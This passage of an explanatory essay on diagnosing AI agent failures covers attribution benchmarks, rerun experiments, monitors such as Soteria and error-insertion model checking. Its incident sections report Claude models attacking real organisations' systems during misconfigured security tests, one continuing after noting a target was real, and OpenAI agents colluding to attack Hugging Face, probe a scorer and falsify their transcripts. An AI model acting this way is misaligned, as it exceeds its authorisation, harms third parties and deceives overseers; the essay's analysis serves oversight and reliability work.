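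The data have other weaknesses. The AI annotator's agreement with human annotators is unknown, and it rated its confidence as high for only 38 records. Wang and colleagues found the kinds of origin the hardest part to annotate. The AI annotator assigned both the MAST labels and the origins, so its reading of a run could have created an association between them. The tasks were questions and programming exercises in sandboxes, and the agents may behave differently in a working company.

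All 95 runs also failed, so the figures can't show how often an error leads to failure. An error in a failed run didn't necessarily cause the failure. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, annotated 2,790 research runs and found errors in 36.9% of the successful ones.

### Answers that no agent produced

A label can assign a failure to the wrong part of a system, as in the 25 Who&When runs where the harness printed the final answer after a content-filter crash. All 25 are by Magentic-One, a team in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs the others. The labels attribute 4 of the failures to the orchestrator and 21 to other agents, mostly the one that browses the web.

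The labels could still be right about some of the runs. The browsing agent may have made a serious mistake long before the crash, and Wang and colleagues also traced these failures to something earlier, with no run in their table of origins starting with the crash. But the label implies that the run would have succeeded without the browsing agent's mistake, which is doubtful if the filter would have stopped the orchestrator anyway. Nobody can settle this from the log alone, because a different web page might have produced text that the filter accepted.

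*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents (2026)* says that an agent is sometimes the wrong unit to attribute a failure to, and recommends the verdict "unresolved" when the evidence can't separate plausible causes. Who&When doesn't allow that verdict because it requires one responsible agent and one step for every run. Researchers then use these labels to score automated methods, so a method that learned to attribute a provider's error to the browsing agent would look accurate.

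### Which step to blame

Who&When's labels follow an explicit rule. Zhang and colleagues call an error *decisive* if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and they choose the earliest such error. If $Z(\tau) = 1$ means that run $\tau$ failed, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected, the rule picks the smallest $t$ for which

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

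It is unclear what should happen after step $t$ is corrected. Zhang and colleagues keep the earlier steps and adjust the later ones "accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting any mistake, even a harmless one, leads to success, because all the later steps are made correct too. If the agent instead generated the later steps itself, the result could vary between attempts. In practice, annotators read the log and judged which mistake had mattered.

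Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, instead look for the first subtask that failed. They divide each task into subtasks with dependencies, such as finding a customer's reservation before changing it, and ignore errors that the agent corrected and that did not affect the outcome. They object to giving a whole task one label because a label such as "incorrect information retrieval" could mean that the agent misread a tool's response, never fetched the data or misunderstood the task. They also separate judging whether the rules allow a reservation to be changed from making the change, since these can fail for different reasons.

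Wang and colleagues use a third rule, defining the origin as the earliest deviation that leads to the failure. *EmbodiedLab (2026)*, a benchmark of agents that carry out experiments at laboratory benches, uses a fourth, which selects the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed.

To see how the rules differ, suppose an agent has to move 1,200 invoices to an archive, and nobody has made a backup:

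1. The agent writes in its plan that the export tool returns all records at once. In fact it returns at most 900.
2. It copies 900 invoices.
3. It counts the invoices in the archive, gets 900 and carries on.
4. It deletes all 1,200 from the live database.
5. It reports that the job is complete.

| Rule | Step |
|---|---|
| Earliest deviation that leads to the failure | 1, the false statement in the plan |
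| First failed subtask | 2, the incomplete copy |
| Earliest error whose correction brings success | 1, if a correct plan would have saved the run |
| Error after which success is impossible | 4, the deletion |

The third row depends on a guess about what the agent would have done with a correct plan. If it would have deleted the wrong year's invoices anyway, correcting the plan alone would not have prevented the failure. Such cases aren't rare, because Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also led to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs.

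In the 88 Who&When runs, the identified origin matched the human-labelled step in 40 cases and came earlier in 37. It was usually earlier because the plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the labelled step only acted on it. This is like choosing step 2 in the example. In the other 11 runs the origin came later, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and a different one caused the failure.

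Finding the step by hand takes a lot of work. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling Who&When, or roughly 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. Automated methods have improved, but not enough to replace experts. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2025 found the labelled step in 14.2% of runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52% for GPT-5.6 Terra on the shorter runs and 39% for Opus 4.8 on the longer ones. The longer runs include the 25 with answers from the harness, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements with doubtful labels.

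Early faults are especially hard to find. In tests on Magentic-One runs, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that automated methods found the faulty step in 8% of cases when it was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third. Later errors tend to leave clearer traces, such as conflicting evidence or a failed call. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges often settle on a plausible cause before they have read enough of a long log. Telling the judge to challenge its answer and look for unread evidence raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.471 to 0.608 out of 1 on 50 very long runs. On short runs, the extra rounds of checking often made judges abandon a correct answer.

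### From the step to the mechanism

Even if everyone agrees that the invoice run went wrong at step 1, they still don't know why the model generated a false statement about the export tool. The statement may have come from the documentation of an older version, a similar tool in the training data or a misleading name. The entry point is still part of the description of what happened, but it comes earlier in the run than the visible failure.

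Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, separate four levels that discussions of model errors often run together. Wang and colleagues' run with the gyms fits into them like this:

| Level | In the gym run |
|---|---|
| Failure event | The agent passed the gyms after noting that the distances were simulated |
| Taxonomy category | Incorrect verification |
| Latent failure mode | Unknown |
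| Intervention | A rule against storing claims that have no source |

Researchers choose the categories, so their number depends partly on how finely the researchers wanted to divide the errors. Arbuzov and colleagues treat categories as a noisy stand-in for the latent modes, which nobody can measure directly. In these terms, a step number describes the event, and a kind of origin such as "decision" is another category. Neither identifies the latent mode, although a category such as "fabrication" may suggest where to look for it.

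A successful repair doesn't identify the mechanism either. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that giving a model a Python interpreter can remove errors in arithmetic, unit conversion and counting all at once. These errors might share a mechanism, or the interpreter might replace several faulty ones. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants the errors to stop, but it matters for predicting whether the same model will fail at a task for which no interpreter exists.

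### What the agent wrote

The most accessible evidence about a mechanism is the text that the model generated before it acted. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tests how far such text can be trusted when language models play Texas Hold'em poker. Software can estimate a hand's *equity* (its chance of winning) and compare it with the *pot odds* (the share of the pot that a player must pay to stay in). Wang could therefore check whether the action matched the stated decision and whether the decision followed from the stated reasons.

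When the models had to state their decision on a separate line, their action differed from it in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. A program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" had found a mismatch in 22% to 26% of cases for Haiku and a Gemini model. Most of that was measurement error, because a model that considers calling before it decides to raise mentions both. An annotator who looks for MAST's "reasoning-action mismatch" in free text could make the same mistake.

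The link between reasons and decisions was weaker. In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%, and correctly stated a rule that required a raise. It then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of Haiku's 653 errors that could be analysed, 33% were misapplied rules like this one, 38% came from bad estimates and 29% were borderline cases. When Haiku misapplied a rule, it almost always played too cautiously, which suggests that it was not simply bad at comparing two numbers. Misapplied rules made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

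An agent's stated decision is therefore good evidence of what it was about to do, but its stated reasons are weaker evidence of why. The study covers small decisions in a game, where stated decisions and actions matched almost perfectly. That match might not hold where an agent could gain by giving a false account. The study also compares pieces of text with one another, so it can't show that the stated reasons produced the decision.

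### Reruns with one factor changed

The poker study also tested an explanation directly. If the model misapplied rules because it tended to hedge, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically should reduce these errors. With the same model and game, the instruction cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. That is much better evidence of a mechanism than Haiku's comment about marginal strength, although the remaining errors must have another explanation or a stronger version of the same one.

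*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends this kind of test for agents generally, with a controlled change to the agent, the harness or the environment. A reviewer of the invoice run could correct only the export tool's documentation. If the false statement then disappeared from the plan, the documentation was probably a cause.

One successful rerun is not enough to show that a repair worked, though, because an agent can pass or fail the same task by chance. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 515 had mixed results, although the model, task and tools were the same each time. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ without any repair, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. An agent that normally succeeds one time in three will succeed three times running in about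 4% of cases, so three good reruns are reasonable evidence that the repair worked. If it normally succeeds two times in three, the reviewer needs eight for similar evidence.

Lee used the mixed results as a natural experiment. For each task, he identified the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models, and compared them with the tools used in each run:

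$$A = \frac{\text{tools in both sets}}{\text{tools in either set}}$$

If successful runs typically use five tools, a run that uses four of them and one other tool scores $4/6$, or 0.67. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. The gap was close to zero for the first half of the run and grew towards the end. One unusual tool call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. Lee concludes that agents gradually drift from the usual path rather than failing through one early mistake.

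This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that errors typically enter in the first fifth of a run, but both findings could be true. Lee's measure counts only which tools an agent used, not their order, their arguments or the text of the plan, so a false assumption could enter early and affect the measure only later, when it changes the choice of tools. The agent in the invoice example would have used exactly the right tools until it reported success.

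The late gap is also ambiguous. An agent that is already failing may try extra tools, in which case the unusual calls would be a symptom. Lee compared existing runs without changing them, and he acknowledges that something unobserved might have caused both the unusual calls and the failures. He proposes a direct test that would split runs at the three-quarter point and return one branch to the usual tools. Until somebody runs it, his estimate that restarting the runs furthest from the usual path would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7% remains an untested calculation.

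The mixed results also cast some doubt on a judgement by Wang and colleagues. They estimated that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 others the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and they expected a restored agent to repeat it. But an agent that generates its plan again may generate a different one. They acknowledge that they haven't rerun the agents to see which controls would work.

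### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Zheng and colleagues did this to find out whether the activations of models that named the wrong step still contained information about the right one. They ran failed transcripts through small open models and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to recognise the labelled step from the activations. On the shorter Who&When runs, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the right step in at most 14% of cases when asked, while the probe found it in 48%.

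A probe can show that activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. The probe could also have learned something incidental, such as where the labelled steps tend to occur in a run. Zheng and colleagues therefore also changed the models' computation. They identified the components that attended most to the failing step and used them to alter components that influence the answer. This raised the smallest Qwen model's result to 38%, from a best of 24% when it was asked. Changing the computation is an intervention, like a rerun with a new instruction, so it is better evidence than the probe alone.

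These experiments concern the model that reads a log, which may not be the model that failed. To study the cause of an agent's error, an investigator would have to examine the same model on the same input as in the failed run. That should be possible with an open model and a complete record of the input, but if the model is closed, only the developer could do it, and most reviewers have to rely on logs and reruns.

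### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 show how much of an incident report is observation and how much is inference. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In these tests, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a machine in a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the environment had left it connected to the internet.

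Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. Its records show what the prompt contained, which outside systems the models reached and what text they generated. They also show some of the consequences, including that software published by one model ran on 15 real systems. By observable form, attacking a real company instead of the fictional target is an action on the wrong object. It was also unauthorised because the organisations had not agreed to it, although the prompt set no limits on where the model could look.

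The models' written reasoning differed:

- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and continued. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 wrote that its action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

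When Anthropic writes that Claude "believed" it was in a simulation, it infers this from such text, the prompt and the models' behavior. The inference is plausible for most of the runs, but it can't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after writing that the system was real. Anthropic also judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The false statement in the prompt and the open connection are plausible causes of the models' attacks on real systems. But all three models received the same false assurance, so it doesn't explain why only one of them stopped.

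Anthropic noted that the newest model behaved best, but warned against drawing conclusions because the scenarios differed as well as the models. A controlled test would run all three models several times in the same scenario, with a simulated internet and with correct and incorrect versions of the prompt. It could also test Anthropic's view that the models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, when it published its account.

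News reports can imply a cause when they describe a failure. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of the test environment, which suggests that they overcame a barrier. According to Anthropic, they used a connection that was already open. The description "reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed" fits both accounts.

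### The OpenAI agents at Hugging Face

Anthropic had begun its review because OpenAI reported a more serious incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined that incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

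The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, although stealing the test answers would seem the more obvious motive.

| Finding | Basis |
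|---|---|
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | Transcripts and messages, with some timings reconstructed |
| Many agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake | The test's design, as the investigators learned it |
| The agents could already produce the required answers | Messages and work that agents shared before the attack |
| The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer | Their written reasoning, which was wrong about the scorer |
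| The main motive was to understand the scorer | Inference from the other evidence |

The third row is the strongest support for this interpretation of the motive, since agents that can already produce an answer have little reason to steal it. That evidence doesn't depend on any agent's account of its own reasons. The attack also grew out of group projects on deceiving the scorer. This interpretation covers the activity as a whole, though, and some of the 700 may have joined for other reasons.

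The transcripts in this case are not a fully reliable record of what the agents did. Because the agents expected the scorer to read them, some worked on ways to falsify them, and in places they made a tool call appear to be a different command. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A reviewer who classified errors from those entries would have recorded actions that never took place. The agents often wrote openly about their plans to tamper, so here their written reasoning helped investigators check the record of actions.

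Raj and colleagues point out that reconstructing the intrusion took repeated passes through the record, each turning up evidence that earlier ones had missed. Even a complete reconstruction would not explain why so many agents joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in quickly. Their reasoning suggested that they wanted to help the group and knew that the attack was out of scope. The impossible tasks may have pushed them towards cheating, and so may the training of the models, one of which the investigators describe as highly persistent.

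Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier incidents during training. According to The Decoder, METR treats whether misbehaviour stems from particular training runs as a separate part of an investigation, and says a full inquiry could take weeks or months. To tell the possible causes apart, OpenAI would have to repeat the test in a closed environment with solvable tasks, then with no means of communication, and then with a model that had not had the suspect training.

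## Using the distinction when reviewing an agent

When reviewing an agent's plan before approving it, a reviewer can turn each form of erroneous action into a question about a step, such as what would happen if the agent did it twice, too early, or not at all. Possible causes then help the reviewer judge how likely a deviation is and choose a safeguard. After a failure, the reviewer records the form of the deviation that occurred and treats every cause as a hypothesis to test.

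Suppose an online shop wants an agent to move its order database to a new server overnight. The plan has six steps:

- A: close the shop to new orders
- B: charge the 40 customers whose payments are still waiting
- C: copy the database to the new server
- D: compare the copy with the original
- E: connect the shop to the new server and reopen it
- F: delete the old database

### Questions for three of the steps

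Repetition is the form to worry about in step B, because customers would pay twice. An omission does less harm, since the shop can still collect the money the next day. One possible cause of repetition is that the connection breaks after the payment service accepts a charge but before the confirmation arrives, so the agent tries again. The agent would then need a way to check whether a charge went through. Another possible cause is that the harness shortens the history halfway through the 40 payments and removes the confirmations. The agent would then need a list of completed charges that the harness doesn't shorten.

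For step C, the reviewer should ask whether the agent started too early. If the agent begins to copy while the shop is still taking orders, some orders will exist only on the old server, and step F will delete them. This may happen because the command that closes the shop reports success at once, although closing takes two more minutes. In that case, someone should correct the command. Or the command may accurately report that the shop is still closing, and the model may generate the copy command anyway because nothing in the plan makes step C wait. In that case, someone should write the dependency into the plan.

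At step F, the agent could jump forward and delete the old database before comparing the copies. If the copy is incomplete, the missing orders are lost. The agent might do this to free space if it gets a warning during the copy that the old server is nearly full. Checking the space beforehand would prevent this. The agent could also make the same error if its history has been shortened and the summary wrongly marks the comparison as done, and more disk space would not help with that.

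Designers of cockpits and control rooms have asked such questions for decades. *THEA*, by Fields, Harrison and Wright, combines keywords for deviations, such as omission and repetition, with 18 questions about what might produce them. One question is whether a person can see the effect of an action immediately, because someone who gets no feedback may repeat it. The reviewer of the migration can ask whether the payment service confirms each charge immediately. If it doesn't, a repetition at step B is more likely. Another question is whether a person can reach the main goal without finishing a smaller one, as when someone makes a photocopy and leaves the card in the machine. The shop can reopen without step D, so the agent could skip the comparison in the same way.

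These questions came from a model of human thought, so the answers may not predict an agent's errors as well as they predict a person's. They still direct the reviewer's attention to the tools and the order of the work, which also shape what an agent does.

### Safeguards that work whatever the cause

The payment service can reject a second charge for the same order number. This stops the double payment whether the connection broke or the harness removed the confirmations. The check has to use the order number, which the shop assigns, because the agent may word its second request differently.

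A required order of steps works in the same way. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, describe a system that compares every tool call an agent proposes with a set of formal rules and blocks the call if it would break one. In their airline example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after a check has confirmed that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. The equivalent rule for the migration is

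$$\forall c : \text{Delete}\;\;\exists c' : \text{Compare}\;\;\big(c' \prec c \;\wedge\; c'.\text{database} = c.\text{database} \;\wedge\; c'.\text{result} = \text{match}\big)$$

In words, before every deletion $c$, a comparison $c'$ of the same database must have found a match. The monitor needs only the calls so far and the proposed call. It blocks the early deletion whether a disk warning or a faulty summary led to it.

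He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. No run with Soteria broke a rule, while the best other method reached 93% compliance. This result is largely by design, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the score measures. The increase in completed tasks is more informative: agents using Soteria also completed 1.7 times as many, on average, as with the best alternative. He and colleagues point out that blocking an unsafe action can leave an agent unable to continue, so Soteria also gives the agent a checked plan of the remaining steps.

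A monitor of this kind can't supply a missing action. If the agent stops after step D, the shop is still closed in the morning, and there was never a call to block. Fields and colleagues list four ways to restrict what a person can do to a system, and one of them covers this case:

| Type | Their example | For the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in, which prevents an omission | A cash machine releases the money only after the customer takes the card | The harness doesn't let the run end while the shop is closed |
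| Interlock, which prevents certain sequences or states | A railway signal box rejects certain combinations of signals | The server refuses the deletion until a comparison has found a match |
| Guard, which makes a serious action harder | A switch has a cover or asks for confirmation | A person confirms the deletion |
| Protection, which limits the effect of an action | A flight control system prevents a stall | The server keeps deleted databases for 30 days |

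When a guard requires confirmation of an agent's deletion, the server should ask a person or a separate program, because the model that generated the deletion can just as easily generate the confirmation.

Other safeguards work only against a particular cause. A stored list of completed charges helps an agent that has lost its history, but not one whose connection broke before the confirmation arrived, because that charge never reached the list.

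Reviewers have reason to address causes as well as block harmful forms, because one cause can produce several forms. A shortened history could lead to a double charge at step B, a second copy at step C and an early deletion at step F, and the payment service can stop only the first of these. Keeping the record of completed steps separate from the history that gets shortened would reduce all three. Blocks can also fail when the information they receive is wrong. If the comparison tool mistakenly compares the old database with itself, it reports a match and the interlock allows the deletion.

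### How many deviations there are

Hollnagel's 1993 list has nine zero-order forms, so six steps give 54 possible single deviations. Two deviations on different steps can combine in

$$\binom{6}{2} \times 9^2 = 15 \times 81 = 1{,}215$$

ways. For a plan with 20 steps, the figures are 180 and 15,390. Even these figures are too low, because "intrusion" counts as one form per step but covers every unplanned action that an agent could take.

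A list of 1,215 questions is too long for a reviewer to work through for one night's work. Fields and colleagues warn that asking every question about every goal is slow and repetitive, and suggest asking the questions about the whole scenario to find the parts that deserve closer analysis. They also note that some keywords make no sense for some tasks. For example, an aircraft can hardly repeat its take-off by accident. Keywords for wrong or extra actions are poor guides because so many such actions are possible. Limiting the agent's permissions deals with these actions better than a list of questions.

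For the migration, steps B and F deserve the most attention because the shop can't easily undo them. The dangerous pairs of deviations are those in which one removes the protection against the other. For example, if the agent starts the copy too early, the comparison should reveal the missing orders, but if it also skips the comparison, nobody will notice until a customer asks about one of them.

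### Software that inserts the deviations

A computer can work through many more combinations than a person can. A method that Bolton and colleagues published in 2012 starts from a model of how an operator should do a task. The software replaces each action in the model with a small structure that allows the correct action, an omission, a repetition or another available action. A counter limits the total number of erroneous actions.

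The analyst then combines this with a model of the machine and states a safety property, a condition that must always hold. A *model checker*, a program that searches all the states the combined model can reach, either confirms the property or produces a sequence of steps that violates it. The analyst doesn't have to guess which errors people will make, and the model doesn't include the causes of those errors.

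Bolton and colleagues demonstrated this on a radiation therapy machine loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine can treat patients with an electron beam or x-rays. X-rays need about 100 times as much beam current, so a spreader has to weaken the beam before it reaches the patient. The safety property was that the beam must never fire at the x-ray level with the spreader out of place.

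With an operator who made no errors, the model checker confirmed the property. When the operator could make one error, it found this sequence:

1. The operator should select the electron beam but presses X instead of E. The machine sets the x-ray power level and moves the spreader into place.
2. The operator sees x-ray data on the screen and goes back.
3. The operator presses E. The spreader moves out, but the power level takes longer to change.
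4. The operator confirms the data, and the machine indicates that the beam is ready.
5. The operator fires the beam, which is still at the x-ray level.

The operator noticed and corrected the wrong keypress, so someone who judged only the final settings would have found nothing wrong. When Bolton and colleagues excluded that keypress from the analysis, the original design passed, so no other single error in the model led to an overdose. They then changed the machine so that it indicates a ready beam only once the power level is right. The new design passed with up to four errors. It protects the patient whether the operator was tired, misread the treatment sheet or hit the neighbouring key.

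The number of states grew roughly exponentially with the number of errors allowed. The model without errors had 1,648 states, and the redesigned model with one error had 114,708, about 70 times as many. In separate tests on tasks of only one or two actions, some models with up to eight errors took more than an hour to check, and one exceeded the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend starting with one error and raising the limit gradually.

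The 2012 method also treats all deviations alike, so an analyst can't tell which discovered problem to repair first. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) adds probabilities from a revised version of CREAM. These depend on the analyst's ratings of the working conditions. The method uses the forms to list possible errors and knowledge of causes to rank them. An agent would need different probabilities, since CREAM's come from data on people. Repeated trial runs on a copy of the system are probably the best way to get them.

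### What an agent's plan would need

To apply this method to the migration, someone would first have to write the plan in a form that a program can check. Soteria has a language for this, in which the agent writes its plan as a set of states with conditions for moving between them. A program then checks whether every tool call has valid inputs, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether any path through it breaks a rule. In one example, it rejects a cancellation plan that looks up the booking time but never checks whether any of the flights have already been taken. If a plan fails, the agent gets a limited number of attempts to repair it.

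The checker also needs a list of rules and a description of what each tool requires and guarantees. In Soteria, an AI model drafts these from the company's documents, and people check them against the policy clause by clause. The proof covers only what is in these rules and descriptions.

For inserted deviations, the checker would also need to model the surrounding systems, including their delays. The flaw in the radiation machine existed because the power level changed more slowly than the spreader moved, and a model in which both changed instantly would have missed it. Likewise, a model in which the shop closes the moment the agent sends the command can't reveal that a copy started too early.

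Soteria checks the plan as the agent wrote it and leaves deviations from it to the monitor. Inserting deviations into the plan would show which ones could still do harm with the monitor running, such as stopping after step D.

Two obstacles remain. The first is that the search becomes unmanageable as plans get longer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents (2026)*, a survey, found no study that applied model checking to tasks of realistic length, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions. The second is that people and agents improvise. In the 2012 method, the checker abandons a path if the operator reaches a situation that the task model doesn't cover. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that real people would try something else. An agent would too, like the one that renamed its account when it couldn't reach Alex Turner in the usual way.

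Running the agent itself avoids that problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control (2026)* proposes producing faulty interactions for such tests by altering the correct output of a clean run according to the failure modes in MAST, or by replaying failures from earlier trials. For the migration, a tester could let the agent work on a copy of the shop, break the connection after the twelfth payment and see whether the agent charges anyone again. A few such trials can't rule out an error as a model checker can, but they cover any steps the agent improvises.

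### A record with separate fields

Now suppose the shop approved the plan without any of these safeguards, and customers complain the next morning. The payment service lists 52 charges for 40 orders. The agent's log shows that it charged 12 customers, lost the connection, and then started again from the first order. A reviewer could record the failure like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Repetition in step B: 12 orders charged twice |
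| Reference plan | The approved plan, step B: charge each waiting order once |
| Evidence | 52 charges at the payment service; a connection error after the twelfth in the log |
| Inferred cause | (1) The error message led the model to treat all 40 charges as failed. (2) The harness removed the 12 confirmations from the history |
| Confidence | Deviation: confirmed. Both causes: untested |

The entry "the agent lost track of the payments" is a guess at the cause, so it doesn't belong under "deviation". If the agent wrote that it had lost track, its statement belongs under "evidence".

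The person on call can complete the first three fields within the hour, and the shop can then refund the 12 payments and ask the payment service to refuse duplicates before anyone knows the cause. To separate the two hypotheses, an investigator would look at the model's input just before the second attempt. If it contained the 12 confirmations, the harness hadn't removed them. The investigator could then repeat the step on a test service with a clearer error message. If the agent no longer started over, that would support the first hypothesis.

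Wang and colleagues similarly grade the links in their records as observed, supported by an intervention, or hypothesized. They also require every step number to point to a place in the log, so that a reader can check it. Their annotator, however, gave one confidence rating for the whole record. In the shop's case, a single rating of "medium" would suggest some doubt about whether customers had paid twice, when the only doubt is about why.

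A review can also usefully record what still needs repair, such as the 12 extra charges, which have to be refunded even after someone notices them. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or a tool flagged a deviation, but none of the responses removed the incorrect state.

*Agents' Last Exam*, the benchmark of long professional tasks by Sun and colleagues, uses a record much like this one. For each failed run, an AI model writes an "analysis card" with sections for the conclusion, the task, what the agent did right, what it did wrong, and the scoring. In the section on what went wrong, the model must separate confirmed errors from uncertain or inferred causes. It must cite a specific file and field for every claim. To limit costs, the model reads a shorter log of the interaction and some other files instead of the full transcript, so it can confirm errors only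 against those.

Sun and colleagues then had a second model assign each card to one category of failure, and this step mixes form and cause again. "Output format error" describes something visible in the result, while "domain knowledge gap" concerns the cause, because it depends on whether an expert would have avoided the mistake. Someone who wants to know what happened in a particular run should therefore read the card rather than the category.

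### When the agent follows a bad plan

All of these checks compare actions with a plan, but an agent can follow its plan perfectly and still do damage. Suppose a courier company's software writes returned parcels directly into the shop's order database, even when the shop is closed, and nobody mentioned this when the agent wrote its plan. The agent closes the shop, charges the customers, copies and compares the database, reopens the shop and deletes the old server's copy, all in the right order and on time. Every return that arrived between the comparison and the deletion is lost. A reviewer who compares the log with the plan will find no deviation.

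Such failures may be common. When Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, only 22% were errors of execution, while 31% came from missing knowledge or invented information and 47% from the agent's approach. That 47% consisted of 30% in which the strategy was wrong and 17% in which the agent stopped early or left out required results, which a comparison with a plan could reveal. An AI model did the sorting. The tasks were professional projects rather than operations on a running business, so the proportions could be quite different for a database migration.

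The plan is only one standard, however. The situation required someone to pause the courier's software, and by that standard the agent omitted a step. In Reason's terms, this is a mistake rather than a slip, because the plan itself left the step out. To find it, a reviewer has to compare the result with the required outcome as well as the actions with the plan.

The questions about forms would probably not have revealed the problem before approval, because each starts from a step already in the plan. Soteria's checks would also have passed the plan, unless one of the rules mentioned the courier. The earlier part of the method by Fields and colleagues is more useful here. Before considering errors, designers describe a realistic scenario, including everyone involved, the other equipment in use and the ways events might unfold differently. For the migration, this leads reviewers to ask what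 else writes to the database.

Reviewers can also add conditions to the plan that the outcome must meet. A condition that all returned parcels must survive the move would have exposed the loss, but only someone who remembered the courier would have written it. A more general condition would allow the deletion only if nothing has written to the old database since the comparison. Reviewers could write that one without knowing which programs exist.
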